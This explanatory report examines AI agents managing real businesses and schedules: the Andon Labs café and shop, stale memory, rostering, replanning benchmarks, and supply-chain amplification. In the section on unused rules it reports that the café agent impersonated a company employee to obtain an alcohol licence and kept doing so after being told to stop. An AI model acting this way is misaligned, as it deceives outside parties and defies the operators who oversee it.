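Some of the best-documented field evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. Its agent Mona has managed a café in Stockholm since April 2026, and its agent Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. People make the coffee and serve the customers, while the agents handle most of the management.

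Mona set the menu prices, hired the staff and managed the accounts, according to Business Today (2026). AP (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave it short instructions: run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them. It set up accounts with wholesalers and messages the baristas on Slack. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, which received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and runs a shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

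Both agents do much of their work without per-step approval. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, reports that Luna approved stock orders and staff schedule changes, and that most of its daily decisions happen without human input. A visiting SFGate reporter, however, wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Andon Labs' staff reviewed at least one important decision, a dismissal.

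Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. It sometimes ordered far too much bread, and on other days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak put the surplus, including 10 litres of oil and 9 litres of coconut milk, on a shelf he called a "wall of shame" in an interview with Euronews (2026). Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna also overbought. During the shop's opening weekend, the staff schedule failed and Luna had to look for cover at the last minute.

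Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's ordering problems on its limited context window. She told AP that once an old order falls outside the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This is the same problem as the missing "200 on order" in the shop example, but in a real business. The missed bakery deadlines are harder to explain. Mona may have lost track of them, never planned for them, or started its run too late.

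Some of these mistakes caused trouble for people outside the experiment. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. He argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

### Rules that the agents had and did not use

Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna sent warnings and arranged training for months, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Stan quotes the co-founder Lukas Petersson saying that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

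The policy was in Luna's storage the whole time, but nothing prompted the agent to look for it. A larger store of notes wouldn't have helped, because an agent won't search for a rule unless something indicates that the rule exists.

Corrections can fail to last as well. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Stockholm, Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and did so again after being told to stop, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. Mona may have lost the instruction or disregarded it, and better storage would fix only the first problem.

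### Lost records, changed conditions and plain ignorance

Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona made this mistake because it had never had information about what the kitchen could do, not because the kitchen had changed or it had forgotten an earlier order.

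A useful test is whether the action would have been right at some earlier date.

| What the agent did | Right at an earlier date? | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | No | It didn't know the premises |
| Booked a 5 a.m. delivery when the driver had no key | No | It didn't know the premises |
| Bought goods it had already ordered | Yes, before the first order | It lost the record |
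| Kept warning a worker who was always late | Yes, after the first few times | It didn't look up its policy |
| Booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff | No | It forgot, or saw no need to tell them |

None of these cases clearly involves a fact that was true when the agent stored it but false when the agent used it. The café and the shop are therefore good evidence of lost and unused records, but weak evidence of outdated ones. The controlled scenarios in STALE are more informative about outdated records.

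Some of the orders don't fit neatly into any category. Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too fast. The spoilage was a real problem, but canned tomatoes were a bad solution because the café used tomatoes only in fresh sandwiches.

### Money and long periods of work

Neither business has made a profit. In June, a screen in the Stockholm café showed that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 since March 15, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). AP gives a smaller starting budget of just over $21,000 and notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. By November, the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many of those days Mona's use of the language model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t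 turn a profit*). The San Francisco shop had $60,000 left of its $100,000 by September.

The surplus stock is better evidence of the harm from bad memory than these losses are, because a working record or a look at the kitchen would have prevented those specific purchases. The losses also have other causes. A café with ten customers a day would struggle under any manager, and an AI manager, unlike a person, runs up a bill for every decision.

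Changing the model didn't clearly solve the problem either. Andon Labs moved Mona from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5, and Grzelczak noticed that Mona then checked supplies down to the box. But on the day of the June visit, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. The café was nearly out of money by then, which could also explain the missing items.

Earlier tests raise doubts about the context window as a full explanation. In 2025, Andon Labs' founders published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine over a very long series of steps. Even the better models sometimes forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered. But the failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up. In Anthropic's Project Vend, also from 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. After an employee questioned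 its discounts, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Models have improved since. Andon Labs called vending machines "too easy" for leading models in its launch post for the San Francisco shop, reposted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. But in the AutoVend simulation described earlier, a simple rule beat four of the five agents. Running a vending machine also involves few of the problems with premises, deadlines and staff that Mona and Luna had.

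### Keeping a ledger of open orders outside the model

The simplest remedy for lost orders is a ledger that ordinary software keeps. When the supplier confirms the shop's order on Tuesday, the harness records the product, the 200 units, the order number and the Saturday due date. It shows the model the open entries at every run. Luna's forgotten policy shows why the harness shouldn't rely on the model to search for them.

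Better still, the trigger can read the units on order from the ledger and count them as stock, as the shop's rule does, so a sale on Wednesday doesn't start the model. The model then can't cause a second purchase by forgetting the first. The closest tested equivalent is the list of pending intentions from Bei and colleagues, but the model had to read that list and act on it, whereas the shop's trigger only has to add two numbers.

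A ledger can also be wrong. If the owner places an order by phone and doesn't record it, the agent buys again. A lost shipment can block later purchases. The harness should therefore flag any order that is a day overdue and regularly compare the ledger with the supplier's list of orders. An order whose confirmation never arrives also needs an idempotency key, which a later section explains.

A ledger also records only what the agent bought. It would have shown Mona that napkins were already on the way, but not how many a small café uses. Someone has to supply that fact, for example as a maximum quantity for each product.

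### Giving instructions an end date

An instruction with an end date expires even if people forget to withdraw it. Under "Order 400 at a time until December 24", the order size returns to 200 after that date, and the harness can enforce this without a language model. The higher spending limit should end on the same day.

What the agent does after an instruction expires matters as much as the end date. When a seasonal exception expires, the agent can safely return to the normal rule. But if the normal rule expires and the agent stops ordering, the shelf is soon empty. When a rule like "reorder at 97 or fewer" reaches its end date, the harness should send the owner a request to confirm it, and the agent should keep ordering under it for a limited time. If the owner is trying to sell off the stock, the agent could still place one more order of 200 before they answer, so the request has to go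 out well before the stock gets low.

Longer expiry periods leave old instructions in force, but shorter ones produce more requests for confirmation, and an owner who gets one every week will soon confirm them without reading. Quarterly confirmation might suit a product with steady sales, while a fashion item may need it before every order. An expiry date doesn't help with an unexpected event, such as a supplier's warehouse burning down the day after the owner confirmed the lead time.

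### Reading the source again

If a fact can change at any time, the agent can store where to look it up instead of the fact itself. The shop's note would read "delivery times are on the supplier's order page". The shop orders only once every ten days, so looking up the lead time, pack size and open orders each time adds very little work, and it catches changes that nobody could have predicted when setting an end date for the note.

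This could still go wrong. In the STALE results, LightMem usually retrieved the new evidence, but the model followed the old evidence. If the harness shows the model both "4 days" from its notes and "7 days" from the order page, the model may use the older value, especially if its instructions also mention four days. The harness should remove the old value when it reads the new one, and put the new one directly into the reorder formula.

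Rereading works only where a current source exists. A shelf count may be wrong, and the owner's reason for an instruction may not be recorded anywhere in the shop's systems. Recording the reason with the instruction would help, as in "order 400 at a time until December 24, because of the Christmas market". If an email then announces that the city has cancelled the market, the agent can connect the cancellation to the instruction. This is an indirect change, and CUPMEM acted correctly on only 43% of indirect changes when nobody prompted it, so the agent should ask the owner before ordering another 400.

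## Staff, appointment and crew schedules under disruption

An agent that manages a schedule often has a fixed deadline for correcting a mistake. A nurse who comes to work a day late can't cover the shift that was missed, whereas the shop can still sell its 200 units if the delivery comes a day late, though it loses a few sales.

Schedule entries also depend on one another. Units of the shop's product are interchangeable, but a nurse's shift on Monday limits which shifts that nurse can work on Tuesday and Wednesday. Airlines have this problem on a larger scale. One late aircraft can leave a later flight without a crew, and *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) lists missed connections and fatigue regulations among the causes of crew disruption.

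People act on a schedule before it takes effect. A nurse arranges childcare around a shift, and a patient takes a day off work for an appointment. An agent can produce a new schedule that obeys every rule but still disrupts dozens of these arrangements.

### One sick call and a broken rest rule

Suppose a hospital ward requires 11 hours of rest between any two shifts and 48 hours after a night shift. (Real rules vary by country and contract.) At 17:00 on Monday, Ana calls in sick for that night's 21:00 to 07:00 shift. The call triggers the agent, which looks for a qualified colleague who is free that night. It picks Ben, who has Monday and Tuesday off, and he accepts.

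Ben is qualified, rested and free on Monday night, so every check the agent made was correct. But he is due to work at 07:00 on Wednesday, only 24 hours after the night shift ends, which breaks the 48-hour rule. The roster software may not detect this if it compares a new shift only with the shifts before it.

If the agent discovers the problem on Tuesday evening, it has to find someone else for Wednesday morning. Carla could come in, but her Tuesday shift ends at 21:00, leaving her only 10 hours of rest. The second repair would break the other rule.

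On Monday, the agent could have avoided all this by checking each candidate's next shift:

| Nurse | Next shift after Monday night | Rest after the night shift | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Tuesday, 13:00 | 6 hours | No |
| Ben | Wednesday, 07:00 | 24 hours | No |
| Elif | Thursday, 13:00 | 54 hours | Yes |

The agent has to look ahead over the longest period that any rule covers, which is 48 hours here but could be a week or more if the ward also limits consecutive working days. Test problems often leave such rules out. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026), for example, omits limits on consecutive working days and longer recovery periods. A planner could do well on that test and still break these rules on a real ward.

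### Repairing part of a schedule or recomputing all of it

The agent can repair only the part of the roster that Ana's absence affects, or it can recompute the whole roster. Recomputing considers more combinations, so it may find a solution that a local repair misses, but it may also reassign people whom the disruption didn't affect.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on travel itineraries after flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable. In 500 cases, one thing went wrong. No valid itinerary remained in 125 of those, so the right answer was to report that. In another 200 cases, two or three things went wrong at once.

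For full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary. The repair program, which used no language model, replanned the smallest part of the trip that contained the failed step, then widened the search if that didn't work. In the third method, a language model edited the itinerary directly. The results below use Gemini 3.8 Flash wherever a method needed a language model.

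| | Full replanning | Repair program | Edits by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption: correct outcomes | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Changes per repaired trip | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the original plan kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Several disruptions: correct outcomes | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes per repaired trip | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the original plan kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

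With one disruption, the repair program succeeded about as often as full replanning and changed far less of the schedule. With several, full replanning succeeded slightly more often, and the repair program reached its five-minute time limit in 12 of the 200 cases. An agent could reasonably try a repair first and replan fully only if that fails.

The comparison makes full replanning look more disruptive than it has to be, because Yuan and colleagues' solver had no instruction to preserve the old itinerary. A solver can treat each change as a cost:

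Total cost = running cost of the new schedule + Σ wᵢcᵢ

cᵢ is 1 if entry i changes and 0 if it stays the same, and wᵢ is the price the planner puts on changing it. Suppose a new roster would save the ward $300 in overtime but change six shifts. If the ward prices each change at $100, the new roster is $300 worse overall, so the ward keeps the old one. A change to tomorrow's shift should cost more than a change to next month's.

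*ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025) gives a small factory example of local repair in stages. The original schedule finishes after 19 time units, but one machine breaks down for 3. Pushing back every affected task delays the finish to 26. The software then moves two tasks to the end of the broken machine's queue, which lets other work start earlier and brings the finish back to 22. It stops rearranging when the penalty for moving work exceeds the time saved.

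### Changing the same commitment again and again

Suppose the agent chooses Elif to cover Ana's shift, but at 18:00 Ana feels better and offers to work after all. An agent that recomputes the roster after every message gives the shift back to Ana. At 19:30 Ana feels worse, and the agent asks Elif again. Each decision was reasonable given the latest facts, but Elif has arranged childcare, cancelled it and now has to find it again. After three messages in one evening, she may also miss the last one and stay at home.

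The ward could freeze each shift 12 hours before it starts. After that, the agent would change it only to fill a gap or prevent a broken rule. The ward could also increase the penalty for changing a shift each time the agent alters it. Like the two thresholds on the shop's trigger, these measures stop small fluctuations from causing repeated actions. They can cost money, though, because the ward may pay Elif extra for a night when Ana could have worked.

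In one *MAPLE* (2026) task, a planner draws up a week's roster for 38 nurses, then receives a series of requests for days off and a change in how much fairness matters. One request refers to a nurse only as the person who made the first request, so the planner has to remember who that was. The task requires a count of changed assignments, but its stated goals are fairness and staff preferences, so a planner could meet them even if it rearranged the roster after every message.

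Updating the roster also doesn't ensure that staff know about the change. If the agent marks Monday night as covered as soon as it messages Elif, and she doesn't see the message, the roster looks complete while the ward is a nurse short. The shift should stay open in the roster until she accepts. A second trigger should alert the ward manager if Elif hasn't replied by, say, 18:30.

### The Southwest Airlines breakdown

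Southwest's breakdown in December 2022 involved conventional software and human schedulers, not an AI agent. After Winter Storm Elliott, the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The cancellations made up nearly half its schedule in that period (Muntean and Isidore, *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022*, 2023). Other airlines also cancelled thousands of flights in the storm, but WPR, a public radio network, contrasts their recovery with Southwest's.

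When an airline cancels a flight, the crew don't reach the city their next flight leaves from, so that flight has no crew. To repair the schedule, the airline needs to know where each crew member is and how many more hours they may legally work.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement covers the cancellations and the treatment of passengers, but not the assumptions built into the crew software or how well the airline kept track of its crews.

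Simple arithmetic shows how manual rescheduling can fall behind in a disruption of this size. The disruption lasted 13 days, so Southwest cancelled about 1,300 flights a day on average. Suppose a scheduler needs ten minutes to find new work for each stranded crew. That comes to about 217 hours of work a day, which 27 people could do in eight-hour shifts. But the facts keep changing while they work. If a share f of the new assignments fails before departure, the total becomes

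Work = number of assignments × time for each / (1 − f)

If half of the repairs fail, the schedulers need 433 hours a day. If nine in ten fail, they need nearly 2,200. The ten minutes and the failure rates are made up, but they show how slow repairs can create most of the schedulers' work. An agent that assigns crews faster would still fail if its record of their locations was wrong. It should treat a crew's location as unknown if nobody has confirmed it since the last cancellation.

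The government imposed the $140 million penalty for the airline's treatment of passengers, not for its crew software. Investigators found that callers got busy signals or waited for hours, that thousands of customers did not get prompt refunds, and that many passengers learned of a cancellation only at the airport. The Department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding.

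Southwest was to pay only $35 million of the penalty to the Treasury. The Department credited it with $72 million for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme for future delays and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given passengers. Separately, passengers received more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) later waived the last $11 million of Southwest's cash payment because the airline had invested $112.4 million in its operations centre. The investment included software for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The Department attributes the improvement to the investment, but the change in ranking can't show how much of it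 came from the crew tools.

### Language models that replan after a disruption

*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) contains 11 planning problems, several of which include disruptions. In one, a family has to be home for dinner at 18:00, but the father learns at 10:00 that his flight will land at 16:00 instead of 13:00. Geng and Chang report that systems built on language models did not start replanning until 13:00, which wasted three hours. A trigger on the airline's delay notice would avoid some of that loss.

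The paper gives no success rates for the delayed flight. Its only scores come from a ride-sharing problem without a disruption, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each planned 123 kilometres of driving when 87 would have been enough.

The same two researchers built ALAS, the system in the factory example. It divides a plan among several agents, stores every change and has a separate agent check the result. When they delayed the father's flight in a similar dinner problem, ALAS produced a workable plan in all ten runs. Without ALAS, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in seven of ten. The failed plans missed the dinner, picked up the grandmother too late or put the sister in a taxi when the family had to pick her up.

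In the ride-sharing problem, one passenger cancelled and another appeared. ALAS again succeeded every time, while the plain models lost track of vehicles or assigned the same one twice. On factory problems with 20 random machine failures, ALAS's schedules averaged 19.8% longer than the reference solutions, the smallest gap of any method tested.

These results suggest that stored records and separate checks help, but ALAS also had a workflow template and an agent that added practical details, such as time to collect luggage, so the results don't show which part made the difference. Ten runs of one dinner scenario are weak evidence about other disruptions, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

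*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) used a broader set of 70 simulated factory problems, with machine breakdowns and new jobs arriving during the work. Ten language models chose which task to run next and on which machine. The researchers compared them with 24 simple rules, such as always starting the shortest task first, and scored each schedule by how much longer it took than the best one found for the same problem.

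| Method | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| Best language model (Qwen3-8B) | 1.0% |
| Worst language model (GPT-5 Mini) | 1.9% |
| Best simple rule | 1.1% |
| Median simple rule | 1.9% |
| Worst simple rule | 51.5% |

A language model was a safe choice for someone who didn't know which rule to use. But a factory that can test 24 rules on its own past jobs could do about as well without paying for a model at every step. The ten models were mostly small or older, so a leading model of late 2026 might do better.

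Cao and colleagues also report that schedules were worse with detailed information about the factory than with a short statistical summary (1.66% extra time against 0.65%). The evidence is thin, because the standard error of the first figure is about one percentage point and the medians, 0.35% and 0.25%, are close.

Factory scores also leave out much of what matters on a ward. DynaSchedBench measures only when the work finishes, so it doesn't count how much notice a schedule change gives, which matters to staff but not to machines. It also sets no time limit on the model's answers, whereas in Gaia2's calendar tasks time kept passing while the model worked.

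### Scheduled actions that nobody cancels

An agent may also schedule an action for later and then end its run. For example, if a clinic's agent books a taxi for a patient's 10:00 appointment and the clinic then moves the appointment to Friday, the taxi will still come at the original time unless something cancels the booking.

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents schedule actions in a simulated home. A typical request is to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The scheduler confirms that it has stored the commands but doesn't check whether they will work later. If a command fails at its scheduled time, the agent receives no error.

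| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at a set time | 50% | 60% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 72% |
| Coordinate two or more devices | 34% | 56% |

Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own schedule barely helped. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures on the second kind of task and from none on the third. When the system reported that the scheduled commands had failed, it recovered from between 55% and 67% of its failures, but a real home can't always detect that a command has failed.

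These tasks test whether an agent can set up a schedule, but not whether it cancels one. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the simulation to include scheduled actions that become unsafe and need cancelling. The agents could view and cancel pending actions. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of the 15 tasks that had them, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 8. Some of those 15 tasks involve waiting or rechecking a room rather than cancelling, and the paper gives no separate figure for cancellations.

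The agents often scheduled an action but didn't get the device into the required state by the deadline. Timing also varied by harness, and Claude Opus 5 did worse in two of the other harnesses. The same simulation's overall scores, which range from 45% to 99%, give partial credit, so an agent can score well even if it leaves an unsafe action in place.

At the clinic, ordinary software can link the taxi to the appointment and cancel them together. Just before the taxi company's cancellation deadline, it can also check that the appointment is still at 10:00.

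### What hospitals have tested

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) tested an agent that books, changes and cancels appointments in conversation. It completed 91.8% of 680 test scenarios. A patient in such a conversation can point out a wrong date, but no patient is there to check when an agent rebooks a whole clinic overnight because a doctor is ill.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (2026) covered only routine scheduling under simulated conditions. It left out urgent changes, patients' preferences and communication with patients, which account for most of the difficulty after a disruption.

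*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes conventional software whose developers repeatedly showed generated rosters to a head nurse and revised the rules to fix assignments the nurse found unacceptable or unnatural. They concluded that their list of rules would always be incomplete, because head nurses rely partly on unwritten knowledge, so they built tools for changing the finished roster. A language model would lack the same knowledge unless someone told it, for example, that two particular nurses should not share a night shift.

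No language model in these experiments changed a working hospital roster, clinic calendar or airline crew plan after a real disruption. Companies may already use agents this way without publishing the results. The AI-run shop in San Francisco, whose staff schedule failed on its opening weekend, is a live case, but it is a single anecdote with nothing to compare it against.

A ward could collect better evidence without putting patients at risk. For a few months, the agent would propose a change after each sick call while the head nurse kept making the decisions. The ward could then compare the agent's proposals with the nurse's decisions by counting the shifts left uncovered, the people moved and how much notice they got, and the rest rules broken over the following week.

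## When automated systems trigger one another

The event that starts an agent often comes from another program. When the shop's agent orders 200 units, the wholesaler's stock may fall below its reorder point, which starts a second agent there. That agent's order may start a third at the factory. Each program can respond correctly to the message it receives and the chain can still overreact, because nobody oversees all of it.

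A chain can also form a loop. Suppose the shop buys extra stock in a heatwave, and the supplier's software responds by quoting 7 days for delivery instead of 4. The shop's reorder point then rises to 162, and the next order goes out about three days early. If the supplier's software treats the early order as another rise in demand, it quotes an even longer delivery time. The loop can continue after customers have gone back to buying 20 units a day.

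### How two extra sales a day disrupt a factory

Suppose the shop orders every evening instead of buying 200 units at a time. It buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a distributor, and the distributor buys from a factory. Each firm's program averages the last five days of demand and aims to have five days' worth of that average in stock or on order. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, show that a firm with such a target orders

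Order = latest demand + change in target stock

Sales now rise from 20 to 22 a day and stay there. On the first day the shop's average rises to 20.4 and its target from 100 to 102, so it orders 22 units to replace its sales and 2 more to reach the new target. It does the same for five days, until the average reaches 22. The wholesaler receives orders for 24 and can't tell that 2 of them are a temporary addition to the shop's stock. It raises its own target accordingly, and so does the distributor. If orders reach the next firm the same day, the daily figures are:

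| | Before | Days 1–5 | Days 6–10 | Days 11–15 | From day 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 20 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Shop orders | 20 | 24 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Wholesaler orders | 20 | 28 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Distributor orders from factory | 20 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 22 |

When sales rise 10%, orders to the factory rise 80%, then stay 40% below their old level for a week. The five-day average reduces these swings. If each program used only the latest day's figures, the factory would receive an order for 452 units on the first day.

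### Four causes of the bullwhip effect

This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. According to Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), Procter & Gamble used the name after its managers noticed that distributors' orders for Pampers varied far more than shop sales, although babies use diapers at a steady rate.

To find the causes, Lee and colleagues start with a firm that never revises its forecast, can always get what it orders, pays no fixed cost per order and faces a constant price. Its best policy is to order exactly what it sold, so its orders vary no more than its sales. Dropping any one of these four conditions produces a bullwhip effect.

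The first cause is forecasting, as in the table. It can make orders vary more than sales even when the forecast is right. If the correlation between one day's sales and the next day's is 0.5, the equations give orders 1.75 times the variance of sales when goods arrive at once, and 2.9 times when they take four days.

Order batching is the second cause. The shop usually buys 200 units at a time, so the wholesaler receives one order every ten days. The shop's daily sales have a standard deviation of 5, but its daily orders have a standard deviation of 60. With ten such shops, the standard deviation of the wholesaler's daily total is about 16 if each shop orders on a different day, about 190 if they choose their days independently, and 600 if they all order on the same day. Agents that share a default start time would all order on the same day.

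Price changes are the third cause. A buyer that stocks up during a discount orders nothing more until the stock runs down, so its orders no longer follow its sales.

The fourth cause is rationing. If a supplier can deliver only half of each order, an agent that needs 200 units has a reason to order 400. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and many resellers cancelled them once the rationing ended. This cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars, according to the companion article.

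Researchers who ran earlier experiments with people had attributed this amplification to the players' mistakes, especially forgetting goods they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues show that firms amplify demand even if they make no mistakes. A more capable model may therefore amplify demand even if it tracks its open orders better, because it faces the same delays, discounts and rationing rules.

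Their main remedy for the first cause is to give every firm the shop's sales figures. In the example, if the wholesaler and distributor set their targets from customers' purchases instead of incoming orders, orders to the factory peak at 28 instead of 36 and then go straight to 22. This halves the surge and removes the slump, but some amplification remains because each firm still adds to its own stock. Lee and colleagues go further and suggest letting one firm forecast and order for the others.

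### Language models in the beer game

In the beer game, the four-firm simulation in which every AIM-Bench model amplified demand, each firm pays for both surplus stock and unfilled orders. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues compared newer agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, 2026). Compared with the students, GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had 77% lower costs. But results varied widely between identical games, and GPT-5 mini's worst game out of 30 cost more than twice its average.

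To find out how much of this the agents caused, Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at 4 units every week. Qwen's orders still differed from game to game, and the differences grew over time and with distance from the customer. An unnecessary order from one agent is real demand for the next, which adjusts its stock accordingly. Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers for each order didn't help, probably because the model was repeating the same poor reasoning.

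*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found similar instability in another four-firm game, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A standard formula that updated its forecasts also amplified the variance, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier when there was no disruption. A script that passed on each order it received caused almost no amplification.

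Much of the amplification came from the agents batching their orders, although the game charged no fixed cost per order. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought in bursts. In two Luna games with identical customer demand, the supplier's amplification ratios were 8 and 134. The experiment used only three demand sequences, which is too few to rank the models.

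Amar also found that the game's software recorded a failed call to a model as an order for zero units. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round. In a real supply chain, the same fault would make a crashed agent look like a collapse in demand, and the supplier's agent would cut its own purchases in response.

### One warning sent to every agent

Agents can also amplify a disturbance because they all receive the same trigger. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) studied a supply chain in which a factory shipped goods through a port to an importer, then on to a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four firms learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

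A closure would keep about 12 units from the importer, so a 50% chance of closure meant an expected loss of 6 units. In 1,000 simulations with an ordering formula, the best response was for only the importer to add half the expected loss to its target, which cut the chain's average cost by about 1%. But a response that looks moderate at each firm can be too large for the chain. When every firm added the full expected loss, costs rose by about 10%, because the wholesaler and retailer drew stock away from the importer just before its deliveries stopped.

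The language-model agents ran on a low reasoning setting, with one model controlling all four firms. The second column compares the extra orders they placed when the warning rose to 70% with the extra orders from a formula in which the importer alone added the full expected loss.

| Model | Extra orders, relative to formula | Average rise in cost from the warning | Demand sequences with higher costs |
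|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 169 | 10 of 10 |

For comparison, the risk of a typhoon added about 28 to the formula's cost on the same ten sequences when no warning came. The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't lower any model's average cost.

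Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost the most, although Opus ordered more during the warning. Sonnet did not account enough for stock already on the way and kept ordering more while the port was shut. Its wholesaler used up the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled.

Without a typhoon, all four models' orders varied less than customers' purchases, a clear improvement on the older results. But the agents knew the range and average of demand in advance, so they had little reason to revise their forecasts. A shop whose competitor has just closed doesn't know the new range or average.

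### Whether sharing and coordination help

The benefit of sharing information depends on which information the agents receive. When a central program sent every firm the current customer demand, costs in Long and colleagues' games fell by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its variability cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about other firms' stock and shipments helped little and often increased the swings. These models are now old, so a firm should test which data its own agents use well.

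Amar's agents used a public message board mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts, yet they still amplified swings in demand. The experiment didn't include a run without the board, so the swings might have been larger without it.

In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024), neighbouring agents negotiate order sizes to reduce the bullwhip effect. The buyer's agent opens the conversation and tends to hold its position, while the supplier's agent usually gives way. A supplier's agent that gives way to a mistaken buyer's agent would pass the mistake along.

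Training the agents together gave the largest improvement. Long and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on experience from all four positions, then let each firm's agent act on local information. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the variation between games halved. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent companies would find joint training hard to copy because they would have to pool their cost data.

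Central control can fail too. In a simulation in Dhar (2025), *The Collaboration Paradox*, a central ordering system hoarded stock and served customers worse than a fixed rule did. The fixed rule met only about 11% of demand, so the result is weak evidence about reasonably well-run supply chains.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automation without a language model can do far more damage in far less time. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the failure in its 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

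The program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them out. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards. In 2012 it wrote code for a new trading programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg.

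From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending new orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

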